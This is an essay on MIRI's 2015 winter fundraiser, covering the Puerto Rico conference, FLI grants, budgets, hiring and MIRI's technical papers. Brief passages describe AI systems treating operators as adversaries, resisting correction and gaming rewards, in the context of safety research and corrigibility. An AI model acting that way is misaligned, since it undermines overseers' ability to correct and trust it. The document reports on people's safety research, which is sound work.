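# MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser: the appeal, the research behind it and what followed

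## MIRI, the Puerto Rico conference and the Musk-funded grants

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable artificial intelligence safe. On 1 December 2015 its new executive director, Nate Soares, opened a month-long winter fundraiser with a post (MIRI 2015) that reviewed the year, outlined a budget for 2016 and set four funding targets, from $150,000 to $6 million. Much of its case to donors rested on events outside MIRI: a January conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter that leading AI researchers signed, and a programme of research grants that Elon Musk mostly funded. Soares wrote that MIRI had received "some of the largest grants" in that programme.

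### MIRI before the conference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its first decade it was better known for public argument than for technical results, and it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It later sold the Summit, and in 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, most of it mathematical. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), payments from the sale and a surprise gift from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb at the end of 2013 helped it expand its research.

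MIRI was still tiny at the start of 2015, when it had three researchers by its own count (MIRI, 2016): Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Soares. Luke Muehlhauser ran the organisation until June, when he left for a research post at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had just begun to fund work on AI risk. Soares succeeded him and largely stopped doing research.

MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. Its programme in 2015 was the agent foundations agenda, a set of mathematical questions about how an idealised, reliable reasoner should work. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the question of how a reasoner can trust a successor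 whose exact reasoning it cannot predict. MIRI grouped both under "high reliability", along with decision theory (how an agent should choose) and naturalized induction (how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself). Error tolerance means designing systems that stay safe when their goals or design contain mistakes. It includes corrigibility, which means not resisting correction. Value specification is the problem of stating or learning the right goals.

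### The conference, the letter and the priorities document

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others had started in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Seventy-nine people took part, according to FLI's annual report for 2015, *Making a Difference*, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the event. The guest list made it unusual. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

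Most of the programme had little to do with MIRI's concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a morning of overview talks followed by four long sessions, on the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the "intelligence explosion" (the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves far past human ability), and law and ethics. Only the third was squarely MIRI's topic. Musk, Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in it, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Muehlhauser, Soares and MIRI's Katja Grace also attended. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so the mood in the room is known only from later descriptions. The fullest are by FLI and MIRI, which both had reason to think the conference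 a success.

The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is firmer evidence, since anyone can read what its signatories agreed to. Its claims are fairly modest: AI research is progressing steadily, its effect on society will probably grow, and researchers should work on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, so someone who thought MIRI's fears far-fetched could sign it in good conscience. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and by the end of the year FLI counted over 8,600. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and five people from MIRI.

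MIRI's influence is clearer in the document that accompanied the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which divides the field into short-term and long-term work. The short-term half covers jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software verification, and it cites none of MIRI's technical reports. The long-term half cites them repeatedly. On systems that rewrite themselves, it cites Fallenstein and Soares for the problem that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a similar system is trustworthy. It cites Soares on the difficulty of writing down human values and on agents that are part of their own environment. The document also adopts the word "corrigible", and near the end it names MIRI as a group whose approaches others might extend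 or criticise. Soares told donors that the document drew heavily on MIRI's work. That is fair for the long-term half, though Muehlhauser was also among the many people who commented on the draft.

The reception was mixed. In a later version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added a passage rejecting the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

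### How much turned on Puerto Rico

In July 2015, Soares recalled in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had worked full-time on alignment a year earlier. He had arrived in San Juan expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but people there quickly agreed that hard problems lay ahead. He wrote that the conference was the turning point, "as far as I can tell", and expected that some people would one day call it the birthplace of the field.

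But the same post opens with the publication in mid-2014 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines much smarter than people could be very hard to control. Soares noted that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all citing it. MIRI later named both the book and the conference as causes of the growing interest. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* linked the growth of Bostrom's institute to the book.

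MIRI's accounts also differ on when it decided to expand. In July 2015, MIRI dated the decision to January, just after the conference. A year later, it wrote that signs of rising interest during 2014 had already prompted plans to enlarge the research team. The book and earlier discussions had probably persuaded a fair number of attendees before the conference, which then let them discover, with a donor present, that others agreed.

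In a review of the grants programme a year and a half into its projects, Open Philanthropy said it understood that the open letter was also part of the reason an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, and that Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

### Following the money

Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI at the end of the conference, according to *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015). He gave the researchers' agreement as his reason, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." FLI repeated the remark in its 1 July press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Revathi Kumar, 2015).

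FLI set aside about $6 million of the gift for a first round and kept the other $4 million for later. The dates below come from Revathi Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016). The call for proposals went out on 22 January, and short applications were due on 1 March. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million. FLI invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May, and a review panel met in late June. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, roughly one applicant in eight.

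By then a second funder, Open Philanthropy, had joined. It was at that time part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how it came to contribute. Open Philanthropy's programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it eventually gave $1,186,000. The extra money also made it easier to fund one-year projects, which were hard to fit in because Musk's donation had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before it decided to contribute. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether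 they included a MIRI project.

GiveWell disclosed that its staff had close ties to several applicants, including MIRI. Muehlhauser now worked at GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two of its analysts. The record contains no evidence that these ties influenced the awards, but they are relevant because Open Philanthropy had people at the meeting where the awards were decided.

FLI has published several different totals for the round. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) gave about $7 million in July 2015, the annual report gives both $7 million and $7.1 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. The 37 awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which rounds to $7 million. The $7.1 million probably comes from the money available, which was $6 million from Musk plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, or $7,186,000. The headline of FLI's *$11M AI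 safety research program launched* presumably adds Open Philanthropy's grant to the whole of Musk's $10 million. FLI does not explain the $6.5 million. One guess is that it is what FLI finally paid, since the July awards were recommendations subject to further checks, and most winners received yearly instalments that depended on progress.

### MIRI's share

MIRI administered three of the grants and took part in a fourth.

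The main grant, $250,000 over three years with Fallenstein as lead researcher, supported the agent foundations agenda. Bensinger (2015) wrote in *July 2015 Newsletter* that it would pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of work. The proposal compared the research to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903, which described motion under ideal conditions long before anyone could build the rockets. Fallenstein's team planned to improve its simplified models of corrigible agents, study agents that have no clean boundary with their environment, and look for ways several agents can cooperate flexibly. They also hoped to start on "ontology identification". If a designer states a goal in terms of one description of the world, and the AI comes to model the world in quite different terms, the problem is to find what the goal refers to in the new model.

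AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on when human-level AI might arrive and what might follow, received a grant of $49,310. Its work included comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers, and collecting historical cases of sudden technological jumps to judge how likely one is in AI. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant, together with $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would fund one part-time researcher until September 2016.

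Ramana Kumar, a computational logician at Cambridge, received $36,750 to work with Fallenstein on self-reference in HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The grant directly addressed Vingean reflection. The problem arises when an agent that acts only when it can prove an action safe wants to build a successor that works the same way. To trust the successor's proofs, the agent needs assurance that the proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent one could "prove" any action safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong and consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency. Researchers had partial solutions on paper. Kumar and Fallenstein proposed to implement them in software, where existing tools handled such reasoning badly.

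MIRI did not name the fourth grant in its review of the year, but the only candidate in the July 2015 announcement is $227,212 to Owain Evans at Oxford, in collaboration with Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI that August. Algorithms that infer what people want from what they choose usually assume that people choose optimally. People procrastinate, act on impulse and plan routes worse than a navigation app does, so such an algorithm can mistake a lapse for a preference. In this value specification project, Evans and Taylor set out to develop methods that allow for such lapses, and to compare the results with people's own judgements of what they want.

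The Future of Life Institute printed the full list of awards, which makes it possible to test Soares's claim about their size.

| Rank of 37 | Lead researcher | Institution | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nick Bostrom | Oxford | $1,500,000 |
| 2 | Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | $342,727 |
| 3 | Francesca Rossi | Padova | $275,000 |
| 4 | Percy Liang | Stanford | $255,160 |
| 5= | Benya Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 |
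| 5= | Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $250,000 |
| 7 | Owain Evans (with MIRI's Taylor) | Oxford | $227,212 |
| 34 | Katja Grace | MIRI (AI Impacts) | $49,310 |
| 35 | Ramana Kumar (with MIRI's Fallenstein) | Cambridge | $36,750 |

MIRI received one of the largest grants, $250,000 for Fallenstein's project. It is hard to argue that it received more than one, because the other two grants it administered were among the four smallest, and the Evans award counts only if MIRI can claim it as a partner. Bostrom's centre received six times as much as Fallenstein's project. Still, MIRI's largest grant was twice the median award of $125,000, a respectable result for a group of its size competing with university departments.

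MIRI's fifth-place grant was also smaller than it might have been, because FLI had encouraged smaller budgets. It told finalists to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and an even higher rate for $100,000 projects. MIRI's main grant was spread over three years, at about $83,000 a year. MIRI planned to spend $1,825,000 in 2016, and all its FLI grants together were to cover only about $100,000 of that.

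## What the fundraiser asked for, and the record of money and hiring

### The case for giving

Soares asked people to pay now for research on machines that, he conceded, "may be 50 years or more away". MIRI gave donors four reasons not to wait. The first was that humans are probably nowhere near the physical limits of intelligence, so an AI could go far beyond them, and even a modest lead might be decisive. The second was that more capable systems find more inventive ways to meet their goals, which makes it harder to state a goal whose results people will like. Soares named this problem after the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The third was that capable systems will by default have incentives to treat their operators as adversaries, since an operator may interfere with their goals. The fourth was that progress is likely to accelerate once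 AI systems get good at writing software.

Only the last of these is about timing. The other three suggest that the problem is serious and hard, but a donor could accept them all and still leave the work to people decades later, who would know what the machines look like. Soares (2015) had argued that summer against waiting. Engineers probably can't add safety at the last minute, he wrote, so if progress speeds up as human-level AI gets close, work that begins then may begin too late. He also worried that the new interest in AI safety might fade, or go entirely into short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars. For these reasons he expected a donation in 2015 to accomplish much more than one several years later. His argument doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, but it does depend on whether the questions MIRI chose in 2015 matter for the machines people eventually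 build.

The winter appeal gave four reasons to back MIRI: its first technical results were promising, its way of working had a good track record, it had already influenced the debate about long-run AI, and it worked on nothing else. Soares added that MIRI was the only organisation specialising in long-term technical AI safety research, and that its independence from companies and universities let it fill gaps they left. The claim to be the only specialist was narrow and probably true that December, since Bostrom's institute at Oxford also did philosophy and policy, and most winners of the FLI grants had university jobs with other duties. It was out of date within a year, because in 2016 Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, to study corrigibility and other safety problems.

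### Critch's argument for a bigger MIRI

Andrew Critch made a bolder case in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, arguing that much of the new safety money would be badly spent unless MIRI grew along with it. He had joined MIRI in September, so he was arguing for his own employer.

Critch wrote that most academics who apply for grants have already decided what to study and fit their plans to the wording of the programme. He reasoned that if safety money pays for research that was going to happen anyway, AI safety could turn into a passing fad. He also thought AI researchers were in "maker-mode", meaning they would try to solve a safety problem someone pointed out but seldom asked how a proposed solution might fail. Computer security specialists ask this routinely, and Critch believed MIRI did too. He thought that if MIRI stayed small, the field would copy its 2014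 list of problems without the self-criticism behind it. He expected some of the newcomers to learn to look for flaws, which he called "breaker-mode", within five years, but he didn't want to lose those years.

His evidence came mostly from personal experience. At NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, more than half the people who asked about his work said it sounded like it would soon be very important. Two years earlier, colleagues had often asked whether a superintelligent machine wouldn't realise that hurting people was wrong. He also described a five-hour meeting as a sign of MIRI's different habits. Fallenstein had started it unprompted, and four researchers used it to reconsider which problems deserved priority.

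Critch's point about grant-seekers is believable, but he named no grant that fitted the description. FLI had also rejected about seven in eight applicants, so its reviewers had many chances to turn down relabelled old projects.

His view that outsiders were not finding new problems did not hold up well. In June 2016 researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of ways machine-learning systems can go wrong, such as gaming the reward meant to guide them. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), that paper was one reason MIRI cut back its outreach to the wider AI community and put the time into closer work with researchers it knew at the leading labs. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had collaborated with MIRI for years, so MIRI may deserve some credit for the paper. Still, it appeared about six months after the fundraiser,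 and MIRI had not grown in that time.

Critch also did not explain how a few more researchers in Berkeley would change what hundreds of grant-seekers proposed, though a larger MIRI could presumably have published more problems for others to take up. Open Philanthropy later agreed with part of his case. It thought the field would benefit from people who study how standard approaches could fail, and that MIRI might be especially suited to that.

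MIRI's importance therefore depends largely on what research universities and companies would neglect if left alone. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public the following October, Soares said he expected universities and companies to leave out a few important types of research. He added that he would think MIRI less important if someone convinced him otherwise.

### OpenAI arrives in the middle of the drive

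On 3 December, Cambridge and three partner universities launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with $15 million to spend over ten years. On 11 December, Musk, Altman and others launched OpenAI as a research nonprofit with $1 billion in promised funding. Soares reported both launches in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015). He had talked with Altman and Greg Brockman while they were assembling the OpenAI team. He wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI join the field and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research as well as research on making AI more capable.

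In November 2021 Soares struck out that sentence and added a correction. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" at the time, but had written only from the optimism. He had also meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation that he hoped would do a good amount of alignment research, but readers could have thought he was hoping for both kinds of work.

Soares's memory six years later is weak evidence of what he thought in 2015, especially since OpenAI had become so prominent in the meantime. If he remembered correctly, donors got a more optimistic picture than his own. That optimism was not obviously self-serving, because a rich new lab that might speed up AI would have been a good argument for giving to MIRI.

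### From matching to targets

MIRI's earlier drives had relied on matching funds. In the winter of 2013 the investor Peter Thiel matched every donation, and MIRI (2013) offered new large donors three dollars of his money for each of theirs. A year later Muehlhauser (2014), in *December newsletter*, promised a dollar-for-dollar match up to $100,000. More than 80 people gave, and the drive reached its full $200,000, including the match, according to MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

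Soares stopped using donation matching in the summer of 2015. GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had doubted that it works, and MIRI acknowledged that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not smaller donors did, so a match would not really double anyone's gift. Soares also thought that matching distracted from the projects the money would pay for. So he published five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and described what MIRI would do at each.

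The summer drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, over $200,000 more than any previous MIRI drive, and passed the first two targets. Soares had said that reaching the second target, $500,000, would give MIRI the funds to expand to ten core researchers over the year and take on side projects, such as hiring one or two type theorists. Type theory is a branch of logic and computer science that lets people write programs and proofs about those programs in the same language.

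The winter drive used the same design with four targets.

| Target | MIRI's name for it | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Holding steady | All current work, with reserves maintained in early 2016 |
| $450,000 | Maintaining MIRI's growth rate | More confidence in the growth plans, more academic outreach, perhaps no summer fundraiser |
| $1 million | Bigger plans, faster growth | Much more recruiting and new research projects |
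| $6 million | A new MIRI | Research on other approaches to alignment, outside the existing agenda |

The winter targets were vaguer than the summer ones. Meeting the $450,000 target was mostly supposed to give MIRI confidence, and nobody can check later whether it did. The top target was more than three times the planned annual budget, so MIRI probably included it to show a very rich donor what was possible.

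### The budget

The $1,825,000 budget for 2016 excluded money earmarked for AI Impacts. Existing research staff and contracted researchers would cost $700,000, and new researchers $150,000, though Soares warned that the second figure could change a lot depending on when people started. Administrative staff would cost $475,000, running costs would be $250,000 (including a little over $100,000 for rent), and workshops, retreats and other research events would cost another $250,000.

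Pay for researchers was just under half the budget. Administration took a quarter, which seems high for a team of six researchers, though it included the salary of Soares, who still did some research. He argued that fixed costs would not need to grow much as the team grew. If so, most of any additional money would go to research, even though less than half of the existing budget did.

Soares told donors that MIRI had generally raised and spent about $1 million a year and could now scale up significantly. MIRI had already done much of the scaling. Its spending rose from $947,787 in 2014 to $1,652,563 in 2015, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2016 budget was only about 10% above 2015 spending.

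After the FLI grants, MIRI still had to raise roughly $1.7 million, and the first two targets were far below that. MIRI could operate at this level because it had a twelve-month runway, or enough reserves for a year, and expected to raise more during 2016. ProPublica's data supports the runway figure. It lists MIRI's net assets at the end of 2015 as $2,256,838. Subtracting the winter drive leaves about $1.9 million, or a little over twelve months of the planned budget.

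### What the drive raised

By the end of December, 175 donors had given $351,298, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). A newsletter in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News* (2016) listed one more donor and $113 more. In July 2016 MIRI restated the total as $328,148. It said it often makes small corrections to its figures, but did not explain this one. The drive met its first target but missed its second, by about $99,000 on the earlier totals and $122,000 on the July one. It was still a good winter for MIRI, whose winter drives had averaged $250,000 over the previous five years.

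MIRI had not planned to use matching again, but by 11 December several donors had offered to match donations, and their offers had brought the drive close to its first target. Later in the month a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match donations made through Raising for Effective Giving, which raises money for charity from poker players. He had started quietly among Russian players and set no limit at first. When donations slowed, the group publicised the offer more widely and he confirmed a limit of $50,000. About $30,000 had already come in, according to updates that MIRI (2015) posted under a copy of the appeal on the forum LessWrong. There is no way to tell how much of this money MIRI would have received anyway, which was the original objection to matching.

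MIRI put its 2015 grants and contributions at about $1.3 million in January 2016 and at $1,584,109 that July. The July figure is the better one, since it is within five dollars of the amount in the tax filing.

| Source of income, 2015 | January 2016 | July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer drive | about $630,000 | $632,011 |
| Winter drive | $351,298 | $328,148 |
| FLI grants | about $170,000 | $166,943 |
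| Other donations | about $150,000 | about $457,000 |
| Total | about $1.3 million | $1,584,109 |

The $457,000 is the July total minus the other items. It nearly matches a breakdown that MIRI gave in October 2016, which lists $467,000 in donations outside the two drives. So almost all of the gap comes from gifts made outside the drives, which are about $300,000 higher in the July figures than in January's. The most likely explanation for most of that difference is a one-time gift of $219,000 from an anonymous donor. MIRI used accrual accounting, which can record a gift when the donor commits to it rather than when the cash arrives, so a quick count in January could easily have missed a late pledge. MIRI has not confirmed this explanation.

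Thiel's support ended in 2015, and MIRI did not say why. Income from returning donors fell, partly for that reason and partly because Jed McCaleb had made unusually large gifts in 2013 and 2014. Total contributions still rose by 28%, but the anonymous gift and the FLI grants together exceeded the increase, and MIRI could not count on either every year. The "surge in our donor base" that Soares reported in January therefore looks less secure than the total suggests.

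### The plans against 2016

In the same January post, Soares set a goal of consistently taking in close to $2 million a year by mid-2017, which MIRI would need to sustain a team of about ten full-time researchers. MIRI passed that level early, with a reported $2,285,200 raised in 2016, up 44% (MIRI, 2017).

MIRI received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist who later joined its board. Without these two gifts, it would have raised about $1,485,000, less than in 2015. Leaving out the anonymous $219,000 from 2015 as well makes the comparison fairer, and on that basis the rest of MIRI's income grew by about 9%. The number of donors rose from 491 to 571.

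MIRI had said that it might skip its summer drive if it reached $450,000 that winter. It fell short, but still replaced its two usual drives with a single one in the autumn of 2016, which raised $595,947 against a basic target of $750,000. Donors made up the shortfall by the end of the year. They gave about $430,000 in December, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when MIRI was running winter drives, so some of the money in the 2015 winter drive would probably have come without a drive. However, the December 2016 total may have been higher because several well-known people in the field, including two Open Philanthropy staff members, publicly recommended MIRI that month. MIRI was not convinced by the single drive, since its staff had still ended up fundraising at the end of the year.

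Income on this scale gives some indication of MIRI's capacity to do research, but it is a poor measure of the quality of that research. Open Philanthropy made the largest gift of 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's technical work, and it decided against making a larger grant that would have paid for four to six more researchers.

MIRI spent $1,764,736 in 2016, about 3% under budget, because it hired fewer researchers than planned. Total pay rose by half, from about $629,000 to $945,000, while all other spending fell by a fifth. Much of the increase would have come from a full year of pay for the researchers hired in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Critch and Scott Garrabrant. With Soares in management, these hires had brought the team to six researchers.

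The only new researcher to start in 2016 was Ryan Carey, who took a junior, fixed-term post. MIRI had seven researchers in early 2017, against its goal of ten. It had slowed down in the first half of 2016 to settle in the previous year's hires, and it ended the year with a surplus of $594,116, so lack of money does not explain much of the delay. But a good deal of the money arrived late in the year. In December 2016 Soares still described MIRI as fairly short of funds, and said that donations that winter would strongly affect hiring in 2017 and 2018.

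The specific positions in the winter appeal did not work out as planned either. Mihály Bárász, who had taken part in MIRI's first research workshop, was due to start in November 2015 but postponed for personal reasons. In October 2016, MIRI wrote that he had signed on as a full-time researcher. But in March 2017, MIRI (2017) announced two other hires and called them the start of its first wave of new research fellows since 2015. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) does not list Bárász among its research hires either. That list may be incomplete, but nothing in MIRI's reports for these years shows that he started.

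MIRI advertised for a type theorist but did not hire one. It held a workshop on type theory in April 2016 and left the project to an intern, Jack Gallagher, while it prioritized hiring core researchers. In early 2017 it expected to leave the post unfilled for at least another six months.

In January 2016 MIRI and Russell won $75,000 from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, mostly to pay for a postdoctoral researcher who would work with Russell and LaVictoire on corrigibility. They could not fill the position in time, and the project was cancelled.

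MIRI expected to reach ten researchers by the middle of 2017. Four more joined that year: Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. But Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) records that LaVictoire and Taylor left. The team would then have had nine researchers if nobody else had left.

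## The theoretical results MIRI reported for 2015

Soares grouped the year's research by the areas of the agent foundations agenda and put work outside it under a separate heading, forecasting and strategy. He cited twelve papers in the agenda's areas.

In its July 2016 review, MIRI separated research done in 2015 from older work published that year. Seven of the twelve papers drew on the older work and four on the 2015 research. The review does not list the twelfth, an overview called *The Value Learning Problem*.

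| Area | Papers from earlier work | Papers from 2015 research |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction and logical uncertainty | Reflective oracles; two overviews | The Benford test; a paper applying reflective oracles to idealised learners |
| Decision theory | One overview | None yet |
| Vingean reflection | One overview | Proof-producing reflection for HOL |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | Quantilizers |
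| Value specification | Concept learning | None |

MIRI's December post presented reflective oracles as an early result of "new approaches", but the review described 2015 as the tail end of their development. Donors could not easily tell from the post which results were new. But counting papers misses some of the year's work, because several 2015 results reached print only in 2016 or later, and researchers wrote 139 posts on a technical forum that MIRI launched in March 2015.

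### Reflective oracles

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has access to the other's code. If the first program chooses heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But the first could have predicted that too, and should have chosen tails itself. If each program tries to predict the other's choice by running its code, neither ever finishes.

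Game theory usually deals with this by letting players choose at random, but it treats players as special objects that the description of a game must list. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted players to be an ordinary part of the environment, as real computers are. They imagined a device, the reflective oracle, that any program can consult about any other program, including programs that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which must output 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle follows three rules:

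- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can query the oracle about its own output, with p = 0.5, and then output the opposite of the answer. No definite answer would be correct in this case. If the oracle answered 1, the program would output 0, so the answer should have been 0. An answer of 0 would be wrong for the same reason.

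Random answers remove the contradiction. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so 1 − x would be 1. So x must be 0.5. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. The oracle still gives definite answers to other questions about the same program. With p = 0.4, for example, it must answer 1.

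Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a consistent set of answers exists without giving a practical way to compute it.

An agent with two possible actions can use the oracle to pick the better one. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. That probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent queries the oracle about this program with p = 0.5 and takes the answer as its action. When several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

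Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. But many games have more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a road are fine if both keep left or both keep right, and in this theory the oracle they share determines which they do. Much of the coordination therefore comes from the assumption that everyone has the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledged that this assumption is hard to justify. It also noted that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers. Nobody can generally tell when the guesses have settled, so this is far from a usable method.

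### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) studied a reasoner that, unlike agents with a reflective oracle, has limited time to think and must guess at mathematical facts it cannot work out.

Their test uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3 to the power 3, or 27. The next number, 3↑↑3, is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. After that comes 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit, and the problem is to decide what probability a reasoner should give to that digit being 1.

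All these numbers are powers of 3, and mathematicians can prove how often powers of 3 begin with each digit. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103. Each multiplication by 3 adds the same irrational amount to the logarithm, so over many powers the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 30.1% of powers of 3 therefore begin with 1, as Benford's law predicts. The numbers in the test are a tiny selection of these powers, and Garrabrant and colleagues assumed, without proof, that the selection has no special pattern. If so, the best guess is 30.1%, and one in nine, the guess of someone who knows nothing about leading digits, would be too low.

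A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.30103, so the paper proposes a more general test. It defines an "irreducible pattern" as a sequence of provable or disprovable statements that looks like the flips of a biased coin, even to someone who uses fast programs to search for exceptions. If the coin comes up "true" with probability p, a good reasoner's estimates should approach p.

To judge a statement, the algorithm looks at a group of similar statements that it has had time to prove or disprove, and checks what fraction were true. But any statement belongs to many groups, and this fraction varies between them. So the algorithm tries a range of candidate probabilities. For each one, it looks for a simple group whose fraction fits, then tests whether other short programs can narrow that group to one where the fraction is very different. It outputs the probability that holds up best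 under these tests.

Garrabrant's team proved that the estimates approach p on every irreducible pattern. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, so the estimates could be poor for every statement a real computer would reach. The algorithm's running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N), where N is the statement's place in a list of all statements and T(N) is the time allowed for each program it simulates. For the thousandth statement, N⁴ is a trillion, and the algorithm considers only programs shorter than about ten bits, which are too short to describe an interesting pattern. The team had not tried to make the algorithm efficient.

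It also left open whether any method could pass the general test while its probabilities converged to consistent values. For instance, if a calculation can't output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1. MIRI developed a separate algorithm to achieve this kind of consistency, but the two approaches seemed incompatible until *Logical Induction* (2016) combined their strengths.

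### Trusting a successor in HOL

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a more general form of the Gödel obstacle that Kumar and Fallenstein's grant addressed. He showed that if a proof system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X itself. A system that could prove in this way that all its own proofs are correct could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

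An agent that acts only on proofs can still trust a successor that uses a slightly weaker proof system, but each generation must then be weaker than the one before. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a way to handle this weakening in HOL4, a version of the HOL proof checker. They worked with HOL4's own logic, "outer HOL", and a formal description of that logic within it, "inner HOL". Kumar and others had already shown that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it, where a model is an interpretation that satisfies the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a particular model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts. When a statement is proved in inner HOL, its counterpart can therefore be proved in outer HOL.

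To do this they had to assume that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists, an infinity so large that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove it exists. Inner HOL cannot use the same assumption, so outer HOL remains the stronger of the two. The construction can be repeated, so that a system that assumes n + 1 of these infinities, one inside another, can accept the conclusions of proofs that assume n of them.

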